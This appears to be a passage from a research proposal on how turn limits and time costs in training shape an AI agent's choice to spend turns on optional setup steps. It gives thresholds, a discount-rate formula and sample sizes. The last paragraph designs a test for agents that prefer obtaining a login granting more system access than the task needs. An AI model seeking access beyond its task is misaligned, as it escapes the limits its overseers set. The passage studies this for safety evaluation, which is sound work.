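| Cost of time | Limit of 50 | Limit of 70 | Limit of 100 | Limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free until the limit | never | any gain | any gain | any gain |
| Discount of 0.99 per turn | never | 11 points | 11 points | 11 points |
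| Deduction of half the share of the budget used | never | 14 points | 10 points | 5 points |

The three costs leave different patterns across the columns, so the test can distinguish them even if the model applies its rule loosely. If the model starts to accept a setup of k turns at a gain of g, and would succeed with probability p without it, its implied discount rate per turn is

$$
r=1-\left(\frac{p}{p+g}\right)^{1/k}
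$$

with p and g written as fractions. A model that accepts 20 turns of setup only for 11 points or more has a rate of about 1%.

The test takes little compute because the offer comes on the first turn, so the software can record the choice and stop. Running 100 attempts at each combination of five gains and four limits gives 2,000 choices and a standard error of at most 5 percentage points for each acceptance rate. The trials with a gain of zero are a control, because a model that accepts those offers does so for some reason other than the step's value.

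A second version should make the length of the job uncertain. With the lengths used earlier (a mean of 60 turns, a standard deviation of 15 and a limit of 100), an agent that maximises its chance of finishing successfully should accept 20 turns of setup only for a gain of at least about 5 points, and 30 turns only for at least about 17. A model that accepts both for any gain, however small, has learned to treat time as free but hasn't learned to leave a margin in case the job runs long.

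#### When the prompt doesn't state the value

A capable model might answer the stated version by doing the arithmetic but behave differently in ordinary work, so the experiment also needs a version with real tasks. The developer first picks an optional step, such as writing a test script before fixing a bug, and measures its value under a loose limit by making the model take the step in half of the attempts and skip it in the other half. If the step raises success from 50% to 60%, about 200 attempts of each kind are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. The developer then lets the model choose whether to take the step under several limits and compares its choices with the measured value.

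To learn what a limit teaches the model, the developer must also vary the limit in training. One could train separate copies of the same starting model with a fixed limit of 100 turns, varying limits that are disclosed to the model, a small deduction per turn, or a discount of 0.99, and then give every copy the same offers. The starting model needs testing too, since it may already prefer quick answers. Each kind of training would need several runs, because Lamb and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same reward differed by about ten points. The offers should not appear in training, or the test would measure what the model learned about that particular step.

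The same method can address the safety question about slow steps that gain access or resources. The environment could offer two steps, reading a manual and obtaining a login that opens more of the system than the task requires. Each would take ten turns and raise the chance of success by the same amount, so a turn limit would affect both equally. If a trained copy accepts a smaller gain for obtaining the login than for reading the manual, and the starting model did not, then something other than time explains the preference, and changing the limit would be unlikely to remove it.
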